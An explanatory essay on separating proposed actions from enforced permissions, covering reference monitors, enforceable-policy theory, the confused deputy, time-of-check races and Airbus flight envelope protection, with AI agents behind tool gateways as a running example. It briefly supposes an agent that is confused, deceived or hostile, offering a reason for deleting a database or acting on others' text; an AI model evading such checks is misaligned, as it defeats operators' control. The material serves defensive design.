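# Separating declared intent from enforced permission in automated systems, with its counterparts in avionics and fraud detection

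## The design pattern and its terms

Separating declared intent from enforced permission means designing an automated system so that one component proposes an action and another decides whether it takes effect. The proposer may be a person, a program, a controller or an AI model. It can state what it intends to do and why, but it cannot change or bypass the deciding component. An operating system uses this pattern when it checks a program's rights before opening a file. So do bank payment systems, the flight computers on many airliners, and software that sits between AI agents and the tools they operate.

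### One request in three systems

In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. If the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the literal request is for the nose to rise as hard as the aircraft can manage. Pitching up too much makes the wing meet the air at such a steep angle that it loses lift, or stalls. On an aircraft with stall protection, the computers compare the request with the measured angle of the airflow and stop short of the dangerous angle, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

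A bank customer orders a transfer of £4,000. The bank's authorisation system looks up the customer's balance and daily limit in the bank's own records, then pays, declines, or holds the payment for a further check. The text the customer typed in the reference field doesn't affect the balance.

An AI agent, a language model that can carry out tasks using software tools, issues a call to delete a database and gives as its reason that the database holds old test data. A gateway between the model and the database checks whether the agent's credentials allow deletion. If they don't, the gateway blocks the call regardless of the reason given.

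| | Pilot pulls the stick back | Customer orders a transfer | AI agent asks to delete a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | The pilot | The customer, through the banking app | The agent |
| Declared intent | Nose up, as far as it will go | Pay £4,000 to this account | Delete this database, because it holds old test data |
| Enforcement layer | Flight control computers | The bank's authorisation system | The gateway in front of the database |
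| Trusted data | Airflow angle and airspeed from sensors | Balance and limits in the bank's records | Permissions on file for the agent's credentials |
| On disagreement | The computers command the most that the limit allows | The bank declines or holds the payment | The gateway refuses the call, or holds it until a person approves |

The *requester* is the person or system that proposes an action. *Declared intent* is what the requester, or the person it acts for, indicates they want, including through an action such as moving an aircraft's control stick. *Permission* is what the system will allow, regardless of declared intent. The *enforcement layer* is a component that checks each proposed action and can stop or change it. The requester cannot alter this layer. It applies a *policy*, which is a rule such as "no transfer above the daily limit", to *trusted data*, which comes from sources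 the requester cannot write to.

"Trusted" here describes who can write the data, not whether the data are correct. An airspeed reading from a sensor blocked by ice is still trusted in this sense, while the agent's remark about old test data is untrusted even if it is true.

Many limits that look like enforcement are instructions, such as a handbook rule that pilots must not exceed a certain angle, or a line in an agent's prompt forbidding it to delete production data. These rules work only if the requester reads, understands and follows them. If an action would still go through when the requester ignored the rule completely, the rule is an instruction. A requester that follows its instructions 999 times in 1,000 may be useful, but that figure describes its past behavior and can change when the requester is confused, deceived or hostile.

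### Who is asking, and what they may do

An enforcement layer that treats requesters differently must first establish who is making each request. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that computer-security courses still assign, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish authentication from authorisation. Authentication means verifying the identity of the person or outside agent making a request. Authorisation means granting a principal access to something. A principal is the entity inside the system that holds permissions and is accountable for their use.

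Authentication and authorisation can fail independently. If a thief logs in with a customer's stolen password, authentication has failed, and the authorisation check, though working correctly, gives the thief the customer's permissions. If a clerk changes jobs and keeps the access rights of the old one, authentication still identifies the clerk correctly, but the authorisation is wrong.

Programs make this harder because a program is not the person it acts for. *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* (Irvine, 1999) describes authentication as the step that binds a user's identity to whatever runs in the system on that user's behalf. An AI agent is a recent case of the same problem. Flight computers mostly skip authentication. They respond to whoever is holding the stick, and a locked cockpit door keeps unauthorized people from the controls.

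### The reference monitor

The standard account of the properties an enforcement layer needs comes from work for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that the systems then on sale could not support this safely. The panel was worried about malicious users with legitimate accounts who write programs to take control of the machine from inside. "Tiger teams", groups who tried to break into systems as a test, had succeeded in every attempt the panel knew of. The report points out that a failed attempt would only have left the system's security unknown.

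The panel's answer was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Users and programs are called "subjects", and what they access are called "objects". The permissions fit in a matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object, where the cell M[s, o] contains the set of privileges subject s has for object o. The monitor lets s perform operation r on o only if r is in M[s, o]. If the cell for a clerk and the payroll file contains only READ, an attempt to write to the file fails, whatever the clerk's reasons.

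Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism that does the checking.

The check must always be invoked. Saltzer and Schroeder call this *complete mediation*: no action takes effect without passing the check. If one path is unchecked, a requester can use it, however good the checks on the other paths are. Anderson allows designers to exempt a program they consider reliable, but that program then becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two requirements itself. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise scepticism about saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the owner may have withdrawn permission since then. They extend complete mediation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which are easy to forget.

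The check must be tamperproof, or the requester could edit it. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) treats this as too obvious to need much argument, but the requirement covers data as well as program code. The study describes attackers going after the file that lists a system's authorised users, which often held their passwords too. Even a perfect checking program gives no protection if the requester can rewrite the list it consults.

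The mechanism must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because they have no grounds for relying on it unless someone can establish that it works in all cases. Saltzer and Schroeder, who call the corresponding principle economy of mechanism, point out that a mistake that opens an unwanted path does not show up in ordinary use, because ordinary users do not look for such paths. Somebody has to find it by inspecting the mechanism line by line, which is feasible only if the mechanism is small.

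(Their list has eight principles. Tamperproofing is not among them, at least not under its own heading.)

Anderson shows a real system failing all three requirements. The HIS 635, a Honeywell mainframe, had a "bounds register" that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. This small hardware check worked for direct memory access. But to read or write files, a program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran in a privileged state with the bounds check switched off. The check was therefore not always invoked. If GCOS III itself is counted as the checking mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. It was not safe from tampering either, since people had already broken into it several times.

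The second volume explains that the check was switched off because an operating system needs to reach all of memory to do its job. It adds that on most machines of the time, a service routine could not identify the program that had called it, and so could not determine whether the request was proper for that caller. A user's program could not read someone else's data itself, but it could call a routine that could. The panel's remedy was to limit operating-system routines to a user's own permissions while they work for that user.

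The three requirements still appear almost word for word in the reference monitor control of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's current catalogue of security controls (CSF Tools, *AC-25*). None of the catalogue's baselines include this control, not even the one for high-impact systems, so an organisation following the standard gets a reference monitor only if it chooses to add one.

Irvine goes as far as calling the requirements necessary and sufficient for any system that claims to enforce access controls securely, but they leave a lot out. The concept is neutral about policy, as Irvine also says, and does not determine whether a given policy is appropriate, so a flawless monitor will still enforce a bad rule. Anderson lists other conditions that the concept assumes, including reliable authentication of every user at all times, physical security, protected communications and working hardware.

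Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles concern the gap between what people intend and what the system permits. Least privilege means that each program and user should hold only the permissions the job needs, which limits the damage from a mistake or a hijacking. Psychological acceptability means that the people who write the policy should be able to state it in terms close to how they think about what needs protecting. If they have to translate their idea into a very different technical language, they will make errors, and the enforcement layer will enforce those errors.

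### Who had the idea first

Anderson's report takes its example of an access matrix from *Protection: Principles and Practice*, a 1972 conference paper by Scott Graham and Peter Denning, which it cites in a footnote. In 2008, after Anderson's death, Denning said that Anderson had acknowledged the paper as his source for the reference monitor as well, though histories usually credit Anderson with that idea. Denning said he had got it from Jack Dennis at MIT, who had probably picked it up in discussions at Project MAC, the university's time-sharing research programme.

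Part of the idea was also circulating elsewhere. Clark Weissman, who sat on Anderson's panel, had helped to build a time-sharing system called ADEPT-50. One of the design goals he sets out in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* is to isolate the security mechanism from everything else so that people can scrutinise it for correctness and completeness, which is most of the third requirement. Most likely, several groups with the same problem were talking to each other, and Anderson's report gave their answer its lasting form. Denning's account is an interested party's recollection from decades later, but the footnote supports part of it.

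### Refuse, substitute or refer

When a request conflicts with the policy, an enforcement layer can refuse it, substitute a safe action, or refer the decision to a person.

Refusal is the default in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a system should start from no access and grant exceptions. Their reason is that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, and the person blocked complains, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists prohibitions tends to let something through, quite possibly unnoticed. A system *fails closed* if it also refuses when the check itself crashes or cannot decide. The drawback of refusing by default is the *false refusal*, the blocking of a legitimate and wanted action, such as a customer's card payment at a hotel desk.

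Referral suits cases that the policy cannot settle and that can wait. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls this kind of rule a "prescript", a step required before access that lets a person judge whether the access is needed. It works only if the person has the time and information to judge.

An aircraft's flight computers cannot simply refuse a dangerous stick command or refer it to someone else. When an operating system refuses to open a file, the file stays shut and nothing changes. But the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down, is always at some angle, and every angle has an effect. If the computers reject the pilot's pull and hold the elevator where it was, a nose that was already rising may keep rising. If they centre the elevator instead, that is a command nobody gave, and it might arrive while the pilot is trying to clear a hill. The computers also have no one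 to refer the request to, since the pilots made it and a stall can develop in seconds. They have to set the elevator's position many times a second, so the design problem is to find a safe command close to what the pilot asked for.

An aircraft can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid a crash, as when it is flying level at normal speed towards a cliff face a hundred metres away. Control engineers therefore define safety in terms of the *safe set*, the states from which a system can still be kept within its limits for all later time. A substitute action has to keep the aircraft inside that set, which is stricter than only obeying the limits at that instant.

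### How alike the systems are

Computer security, aviation and banking developed this pattern largely separately, to guard against different dangers. All three fit into one table, which is a reason to use lessons from one field in another, but whether a lesson applies in the new field needs testing each time.

Computer security and avionics start from nearly opposite assumptions. Anderson's panel assumed a hostile requester and working hardware, and reported that hardware faults had generally had little security impact. An aircraft designer assumes that the pilot may be tired or startled but is not trying to subvert the computers, and that parts will certainly break. The designer worries most about *common-cause failure*, in which one fault simultaneously disables components meant to back each other up. Three identical airspeed sensors are little help if ice blocks all of them. A proof that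 nobody can bypass a security check therefore doesn't rule out a common-cause failure such as icing, and redundancy may not stop an attacker who can fool every copy in the same way.

The AI agent is hard to classify because it can resemble either case. Deleting a database looks like the file case, where refusal does little harm and the data can wait. But an agent halfway through moving customer records between databases is more like the aircraft. If the gateway refuses the next step, half the records are in the old database and half in the new, so someone must decide beforehand what the system should do in that situation.

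## What a check on actions can and cannot enforce

A reference monitor can check only a program's actions, so it cannot enforce some policies even if nobody can bypass or alter it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider of Cornell University identified this limit for the simplest kind of enforcement layer, which follows a program step by step and stops it when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most operating-system access checks are of this kind.

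### Schneider's result

Schneider treats a run of a program as a sequence of steps, which may end or go on forever. A policy can depend on all the runs a program could produce, but the monitor has only the steps of the current run so far. Three conditions follow from this.

1. The monitor observes one run, so the policy has to be a test p that each run passes or fails by itself. A program satisfies the policy exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ it can produce.
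2. The monitor has no information about future steps, and the program may stop at any moment. If the steps so far, τ, fail the test, the monitor can't let them stand in the hope that later steps will put things right. So if p(τ) is false, p must also be false for every continuation of τ.
3. The monitor has to act at some definite point. If a run fails the test, some finite opening part of it must already fail.

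A policy that meets all three conditions is a *safety property*, usually summarized as "nothing bad ever happens", where the bad thing happens at an identifiable moment and nothing later undoes it. "Safety" here has nothing to do with how dangerous the bad thing is, and a safety property is different from the safe set of control engineering. Schneider's theorem is that no monitor of this kind can exactly enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

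"Never pay more than 100 in total" is a safety property, because once the total passes 100, no later payment can bring it back down. Suppose a program pays 40, then 35, then asks to pay 30. The third payment would bring the total to 105, so the monitor stops the program before making it. If the policy only limits the total net of refunds at the end of the run, it is no longer a safety property, because a refund could still bring a total of 105 back within the limit. The policy's author can fix that by requiring the net total to stay within 100 at every moment.

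"The program eventually files the claim" is a *liveness property*, a policy that requires something good to happen eventually, rather than a safety property. However long the claim has been waiting, the program might file it at the next step, so the monitor never reaches a point where the failure is final. Stopping the program would only guarantee that the claim is never filed. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor forbids a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

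The requirement "The output reveals nothing about the secret" fails the first condition because whether a run meets it depends on what the program would have done in other runs. Suppose a program prints 7 when the secret is 7. It leaks the secret if it would have printed 3 for a secret of 3, but not if it prints 7 whatever the secret is. The run is identical in both cases.

Designers who want to prevent leaks therefore use a stricter policy that a monitor can enforce. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read", where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the state "file read" and stops the program if it then tries to send a message. This policy causes false refusals. For example, a program that has read a list of public holidays can no longer send an email. The policy's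 author also has to define "send" to cover every way the system can send a message, and there may be many, some of them obscure.

### Actions the monitor can only observe

Adding a deadline to the claim policy makes it a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it. If the policy is "The program files the claim within 30 days", nothing can undo the failure once the thirtieth day has passed without a claim. The monitor can't prevent that failure because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider was aware of the problem and claimed only that every enforceable policy is a safety property, not that every safety property is enforceable.

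*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent, called controllable, from actions that it can only observe. Logins are controllable, while failures and clock ticks are only observable. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by counting ticks and blocking logins in the meantime. It can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because the violation occurs when the clock ticks past the deadline, and the monitor can't prevent that tick.

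They prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when it meets three conditions. A run with no steps must comply. A computer must be able to decide whether any finite sequence of steps could be the start of a compliant run. And every run that breaks the policy must contain a controllable action after which no continuation could comply. For policies written as finite-state machines, an algorithm can check these conditions before anyone builds the monitor, although this can take a lot of computation in the worst case. No algorithm can do this in general for policies that need a more powerful machine, one with an unlimited stack.

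Any one system in an ordinary organisation can observe but not prevent much of what matters there. Basin and colleagues mention administrative actions, such as assigning roles. If the personnel department assigns roles, a payment gateway can't enforce "nobody is both buyer and approver". It can refuse approvals from anyone who currently holds both roles, because approvals pass through it.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

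Schneider's monitor ends the program at the first attempted violation. He argues that letting the program try a different action instead would not enlarge the class of enforceable policies. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) found that a monitor can enforce more policies if it edits the program's actions before they reach the outside world, by suppressing actions or inserting its own.

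To enforce a policy, such a monitor must be both sound and transparent. It is sound if everything it lets out obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the policy. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could trivially enforce any policy by letting nothing out.

The main example is a market where customers take apples and pay for them, in either order. The policy is that every take(n) has a matching pay(n). When a customer takes three apples, a monitor that can only halt must either allow take(3) and risk the customer leaving without paying, or halt and risk stopping an honest customer who was about to pay. An editing monitor suppresses take(3) and waits. If pay(3) comes next, it releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and drops the transaction. Databases use the same method to ensure that a transaction happens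 completely or not at all.

A monitor can hold back a program's actions until the actions so far comply with the policy, then release them. If every run ends, this method can enforce any policy that a computer can test, provided that a run with no actions complies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* considers programs that may run forever, where the method covers fewer policies. The monitor must keep reaching points at which all the actions so far comply, so that it can release them. The policy must be one that an endless run obeys exactly when infinitely many of its finite opening parts do.

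A policy may require a program to close every file it opens. Suppose the program always opens file 2 before closing file 1, and always reopens file 1 before closing file 2. It eventually closes each file, but after the start at least one is always open, so a monitor that waits for both to be closed will wait forever.

The method can enforce a policy similar to the claim policy. Ligatti and colleagues consider the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back all the program's actions until it requests the audit. If the program never requests one, nothing it does takes effect, and the empty run counts as compliant. This usefully guarantees that unaudited work has no effect, but it doesn't make an audit happen. Applied to an insurance claim, the same method would leave the claimant with no claim if the program never filed one. The monitor could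 file the claim itself only if it had the contents of the form and any signature the insurer requires.

How much of this carries over to practice depends on whether the monitor can delay an action until it sees what the program does next. It can't do this with an email if the program's next step depends on the reply, because there is no reply until the email is sent. The 2003 report shows that if the monitor must pass on each action of a compliant run before it handles the next, and the program may do anything in any order, then the monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can insert and suppress actions. Flight computers are in roughly this position, since they can alter a stick command but can't hold it for a minute to see what the pilot does next.

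### Caps, totals and memory

Suppose a company wants its purchasing program to spend at most 100 in total, and an administrator sets a cap of 100 per payment. If the program makes two payments of 100, both pass the check, but the company has spent 200.

To cap the running total, the monitor must also track s, the amount paid so far, which starts at 0. It allows a payment of x only if s + x ≤ 100, and then adds x to s. The first payment of 100 passes because 0 + 100 = 100, but the monitor blocks the second because 100 + 100 = 200.

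Both rules are safety properties, but the cap on the total requires memory.

| Policy | What the monitor has to remember |
|---|---|
| No payment above 100 | Nothing |
| No message after reading a file | One bit: whether the program has read a file |
| No more than 100 in total | One number |
| No more than 100 in any 24 hours | The amount and time of each payment in the last 24 hours |
| Never pay the same invoice twice | The number of every invoice paid so far |

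Schneider's theory allows a monitor to have infinitely many states, which no real computer has. He thought this would rarely matter, since the policies in use when he wrote needed only modest storage. That still seems right for the policies in the table, since even a long list of invoice numbers takes little storage.

Deciding what to record, and across which systems, is harder, and a mistake there can defeat the cap even when the arithmetic is correct. If the company has two payment gateways and each keeps its own total, the program can spend 100 through each. If a gateway resets s to 0 whenever it restarts, the cap lasts only until the next restart. If the monitor keeps one total per employee, two employees can pay the same supplier 100 each.

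The combination may also involve different kinds of action. A clerk may be allowed both to register new suppliers and to approve invoices, and both are routine. A clerk who registers a fictitious supplier and then approves its invoice has committed fraud in two permitted steps. A monitor that remembers who registered each supplier can catch this, but somebody has to think of the rule first. A policy's author can review 50 kinds of action in an afternoon, but those 50 form 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 ordered triples. Nearly all of these are harmless, so blanket bans would mostly block legitimate actions. Money is easier to check because amounts add up, so one total covers every sequence of payments. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) includes budget and rate checks of this sort in a proposed design for controlling AI agents' tool calls. Other properties, such as the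 sensitivity of documents that someone reads one after another, have no comparable total.

### The confused deputy

A monitor can also fail on a single action if the program performing it is acting for someone else. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the company had given it permission to write to files in SYSX. The customers' billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. Anyone running the compiler could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose BILL. When the compiler asked to open BILL for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

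Nobody had bypassed or tampered with the check. The compiler had permission to write to BILL, although the user did not. The compiler had authority from two sources, the company's licence and the user's request, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever the company added one. Anderson's panel proposed limiting a routine to its user's permissions, but that fails here because the compiler also had to write the statistics file, which needed protection from users. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing one of its two authorities before opening a file. This would have stopped the attack on BILL, but some applications needed more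 than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protection.

Hardy's answer was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. Programs can't forge capabilities. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for BILL couldn't make the compiler write to it by typing its name. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* explain how modern Unix systems can do something similar. A separate launcher program with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open file handle instead of a name.

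Hardy reports that capability systems were fast, and smaller than comparable systems based on access lists. He gives no figures, and he was senior architect at a company with its own capability system. He concedes that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. He concludes that capabilities have to be the foundation, which means that anyone with an existing system would have to rebuild it.

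Other objections concern administration. With an access list, an auditor can look up everyone who may use a file. With capabilities, the auditor has to find out who holds a token. An owner who may want to revoke permission must also plan for it in advance, for instance by handing out a token for an intermediary that the owner can switch off. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog by practitioners who favour capabilities, attributes some of the resistance to academic tribalism and engineers' wariness of novelty, which may be true but doesn't answer these objections.

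A more fundamental problem is that capabilities stop only some confused-deputy attacks. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) defines these attacks precisely for a small formal programming language. A program is free of them if, for every protected location, the attacker either has no influence on the value that ends up there or could have written that value directly. Under this definition, capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker picks the location, as in Hardy's story, but not attacks in which the deputy properly holds the capability and the attacker influences what it writes. For example, a web server might copy a visitor's text into a protected database, or a program might write either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a setting the attacker controls.

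I don't think it matters much whether we call these a different problem that Hardy never promised to solve, because the owner of the database has a corrupted record either way.

Rajani and colleagues propose tracking the provenance of data instead. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and blocks any value with a low label from being written to a protected location. To catch the 41-or-42 case, it must also track which data determined the branch a program took, which slows the program. Some influence is legitimate. A customer who submits a longer program to Tymshare's compiler should get a larger bill, so somebody has to mark that influence as acceptable.

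The problem has returned with AI agents, which often use their own credentials to act on text from other people. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, recommends capabilities for these agents.

### Between the check and the use

A check uses the facts as they stand when it runs, but those facts can change before the action happens. Security engineers call this problem *time of check to time of use*. It can defeat even the cap on the running total. Suppose two requests to pay 100 arrive at the same instant and two copies of the monitor handle one each. Each copy reads s = 0, calculates 0 + 100 = 100, and approves. The company has again spent 200, although the rule would have refused the second payment if the requests had arrived one after the other. The remedy is to make reading, comparing and updating s a single indivisible step, so that the monitor checks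 the second request only after s has risen to 100, and refuses it.

With files, the weak point is usually the name. Suppose a program checks that a user may write to a file called "report", and then opens "report". If the user makes that name point to the billing file between the two steps, the program opens the billing file instead. The program can avoid this by opening the file first, checking the file it has opened, and writing through the same handle. The handle stays attached to that file even if someone changes what the name points to, which is another advantage of passing handles or capabilities instead of names.

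In both cases, the action that takes effect must be the one that passed the check, and the conditions under which it passed must still hold. Sharma and Shah require the first of these for AI agents, so an approved action must determine exactly what the system then executes. The second requirement is harder to meet when the relevant facts lie outside the system. A manager may approve a payment at nine o'clock to a supplier that goes bankrupt at eleven. The company can let approvals expire after an hour, or check again just before paying, but some time will always pass between the last check and the payment.

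Monitors that delay actions lengthen the interval. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that an action may behave differently if the monitor releases it later. In their apple market example, the monitor holds take(3) until pay(3) arrives, and by then another customer may have taken the apples.

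## Flight envelope protection: limiting what a pilot can command

*Flight envelope protection* replaces a pilot's dangerous stick commands with safe ones. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft stays controllable and intact. The Airbus A320, in service since 1988, was the first airliner whose software protected the whole envelope. Traverse, one of the engineers who developed the design, writes in *(Careful) Disruption for Safety* (2026) that it was disruptive because it used software in critical applications and limited the pilot's authority.

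### From the stick to the elevator

In older airliners, rods, cables and pulleys link the pilot's controls to the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces. How far the pilot pulls the column back determines how far the elevator moves. The effect on the aircraft depends on its speed, weight and balance, so the pilot watches the result and adjusts.

On a fly-by-wire Airbus, the computers treat the stick's position as a request for a result (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001, *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*). The pilot requests a *load factor* by moving the stick forwards or backwards, and a rate of roll by moving it sideways. The load factor is the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight. In level flight it is 1, usually written 1 g. At 2.5 g, everyone on board feels two and a half times as heavy as usual.

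In simplified form, a pull on the stick has these effects:

1. Sensors in the stick convert its position into an electrical signal.
2. The computers convert the signal into a requested load factor, n_req. With the stick centred in level flight, n_req is 1 g.
3. The computers limit the request. If the limits are −1 g and 2.5 g, the target is n_target = min(2.5, max(−1, n_req)).
4. They compare the target with the load factor that the aircraft's sensors are measuring.
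5. They signal the hydraulic actuators to move the elevator in the direction that closes the gap.
6. The aircraft responds, the sensors measure the response, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the pilot requests 2 g while the aircraft is at 1.2 g. The computers use the elevator to raise the nose until the load factor reaches 2 g. If a gust supplies the missing 0.8 g first, they ease the elevator back, although the stick hasn't moved. (The real control laws also use the rate at which the nose is rising. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, describe the protections as orders that the computers add to the pilot's.)

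The policy is much easier to write if the system treats stick input as a request for a result, such as a load factor, rather than an elevator angle. An elevator angle that is harmless at low speed could overstress the aircraft at high speed, so a limit on elevator angle would need a different value for every condition. Too much load damages the structure at any speed, so the policy can limit load factor directly.

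### The limits and their values

The *control law* is the relationship between the pilot's stick input and the aircraft's response. Airbus calls the usual one, with all protections working, *normal law*. The values below are for the A350-900. Most come from *Special Conditions* (2014), in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set extra requirements for that aircraft. The speed limits come from an FAA proposal on overspeed protection (2014).

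| Quantity | If the pilot lets go of the stick | If the pilot holds the stick at its stop |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps and slats retracted | Returns to about 1 g | 2.5 g or −1 g |
| Load factor, flaps or slats extended | Returns to about 1 g | 2 g or 0 g |
| Pitch attitude | No separate threshold | 30° nose up or 15° nose down |
| Bank angle | Returns to 33° if it was steeper | 67°, or 45° above maximum operating speed |
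| Speed | Returns below maximum operating speed | Settles 10 knots, or Mach 0.02, below the design dive speed |
| Angle of attack | Returns to a threshold below the stall | A higher maximum, still below the stall |

Bank, speed and angle of attack each have two boundaries, and the pilot can cross the inner one only by holding the stick deflected. Overspeed protection on the A350, for example, starts to raise the nose when the aircraft is 10 knots, or Mach 0.02, above its maximum operating speed. If the pilot keeps pushing the stick forward, the aircraft can go somewhat faster, but not past the outer boundary. For the A320, Briere and colleagues put the start of this protection at 6 knots above maximum operating speed and give the same limits on pitch and load factor (2.5 g and −1 g).

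The bank limit closely matches the load limit. An aircraft turning at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ to hold its height. That is 2 g at 60° and about 2.56 g at 67°, so the aircraft would sink in a much steeper turn even at the highest load factor the computers allow.

The thresholds for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, depend on the aircraft's weight and its flap and slat settings, so there is no single published value.

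The FAA's load factors are minimums. The positive limit "must not be less than" 2.5 g with the flaps retracted, so a manufacturer may not program the computers to stop the pilot at 2 g. A pilot might need 2.4 g to avoid a hill and would have no time to contest a lower limit. In conditions from 2023, the FAA notes that envelope protection can restrict manoeuvrability, and requires that it not interfere with the manoeuvres a pilot needs in an emergency. The FAA therefore treats a false refusal as a safety problem in itself.

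### At the edge of the stall

Near the stall, the computers change how they read the stick. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes the A320's version in its report on US Airways flight 1549. Above a threshold, which Airbus calls AlphaProt, the stick no longer requests a load factor. It requests an angle of attack between AlphaProt and a maximum, AlphaMax:

α_target = α_prot + s × (α_max − α_prot)

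Here s is the fraction of full backward travel, from 0 (stick released) to 1 (stick fully back). With invented thresholds of 12° and 16°, a half pull commands an angle of attack of 14° and a full pull commands 16°. If the wing would stall at 18°, the pilot cannot command a stall with the stick.

Test crews first find the stall angle in flight, then tune the protection thresholds, according to Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023). The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the A321neo XLR require that pilots be unable to stall the aircraft by manoeuvring it. To demonstrate this, test pilots must pull the stick to its stop in straight flight and in 30° banked turns, with and without power, and hold it there until the aircraft settles.

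Limiting the angle of attack prevents a stall, but an aircraft without enough thrust will sink at any angle. Airbus therefore adds a function called alpha floor, which automatically increases thrust when the angle of attack gets too high. This helps keep the aircraft in the safe set, as long as the engines work.

On 15 January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, shortly after take-off from New York, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries. Although the crew couldn't finish the checklist for a double engine failure, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail. The NTSB found that this improved the outcome by keeping the aircraft in normal law, the flight control mode that includes stall protection.

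The protection also limited the captain's commands during the landing. The aircraft was flying more slowly than he intended, and in the last 150 feet its speed was low enough to activate the protection. In the last 50 feet he pulled the stick fully back to *flare*, or raise the nose to soften the touchdown. Further features of the protection, which can weaken a nose-up command, kept the aircraft from reaching AlphaMax. The FAA's accident summary, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, says the protection inhibited the flare, and gives an angle of attack of about 13° and a speed of about 125 knots at touchdown. The NTSB's findings put more weight on the low speed, which had already raised the angle of attack and left less room to increase it in the flare.

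A spoken warning, "SPEED SPEED SPEED", might have alerted the crew earlier, but warnings about the approaching ground override it, and those sounded repeatedly during the descent.

It's hard to say whether the passengers would have been better off without the extra features. A few more degrees might have softened the impact, but an unprotected aircraft with its stick fully back could have stalled just above the water. The clearer lesson is that pilots need to understand the protection. The NTSB recommended that Airbus operators teach them about the features that can change how the nose responds. A pilot who believes a full pull always gives the maximum angle will plan the landing around a manoeuvre the computers may not permit.

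The same protection had contributed to an accident eight years earlier. On 7 February 2001, Iberia flight 1456, an A320, was landing at Bilbao in strong gusts when its angle-of-attack protection activated close to the runway. Both pilots pulled back on their sticks, but the protection kept the nose from rising. The aircraft hit the runway hard and its nose gear collapsed, though nobody died. Spain's accident investigators concluded that the design hadn't allowed for that combination of gusts, wind shear and stick movements by both pilots. Airbus later changed the software. The aircraft didn't stall, as the protection's policy required, but the policy didn't account for how fast the aircraft was approaching the ground.

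### Hard and soft limits

Airbus uses *hard limits*, which the pilot cannot exceed in normal law, however hard they pull. Boeing chose *soft limits* for the 777 and later the 787. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the controls push back harder, but the pilot can still exceed the limit with enough force.

That makes Boeing's limits instructions rather than enforcement, though with a strong physical reminder. They separate deliberate requests from careless ones, since a pilot is unlikely to pull that hard by accident. But a startled pilot might do so by reflex, and the computers can't distinguish a reflex from a decision. A crew can also get past Airbus's limits by forcing the aircraft out of normal law, although that takes time and deliberate steps.

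The case for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency, and that the aircraft can withstand more load than its limits allow. Certification rules require the structure to withstand 1.5 times the limit load, which is 3.75 g for a 2.5 g limit. In 1985 China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, fell into a near-vertical dive over the Pacific. The crew pulled out at an estimated 5.5 g, which damaged the tail but saved everyone on board. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have made that recovery much less likely. The FAA acknowledges that some pilots have come to count on this extra capacity to recover from upsets and avoid collisions.

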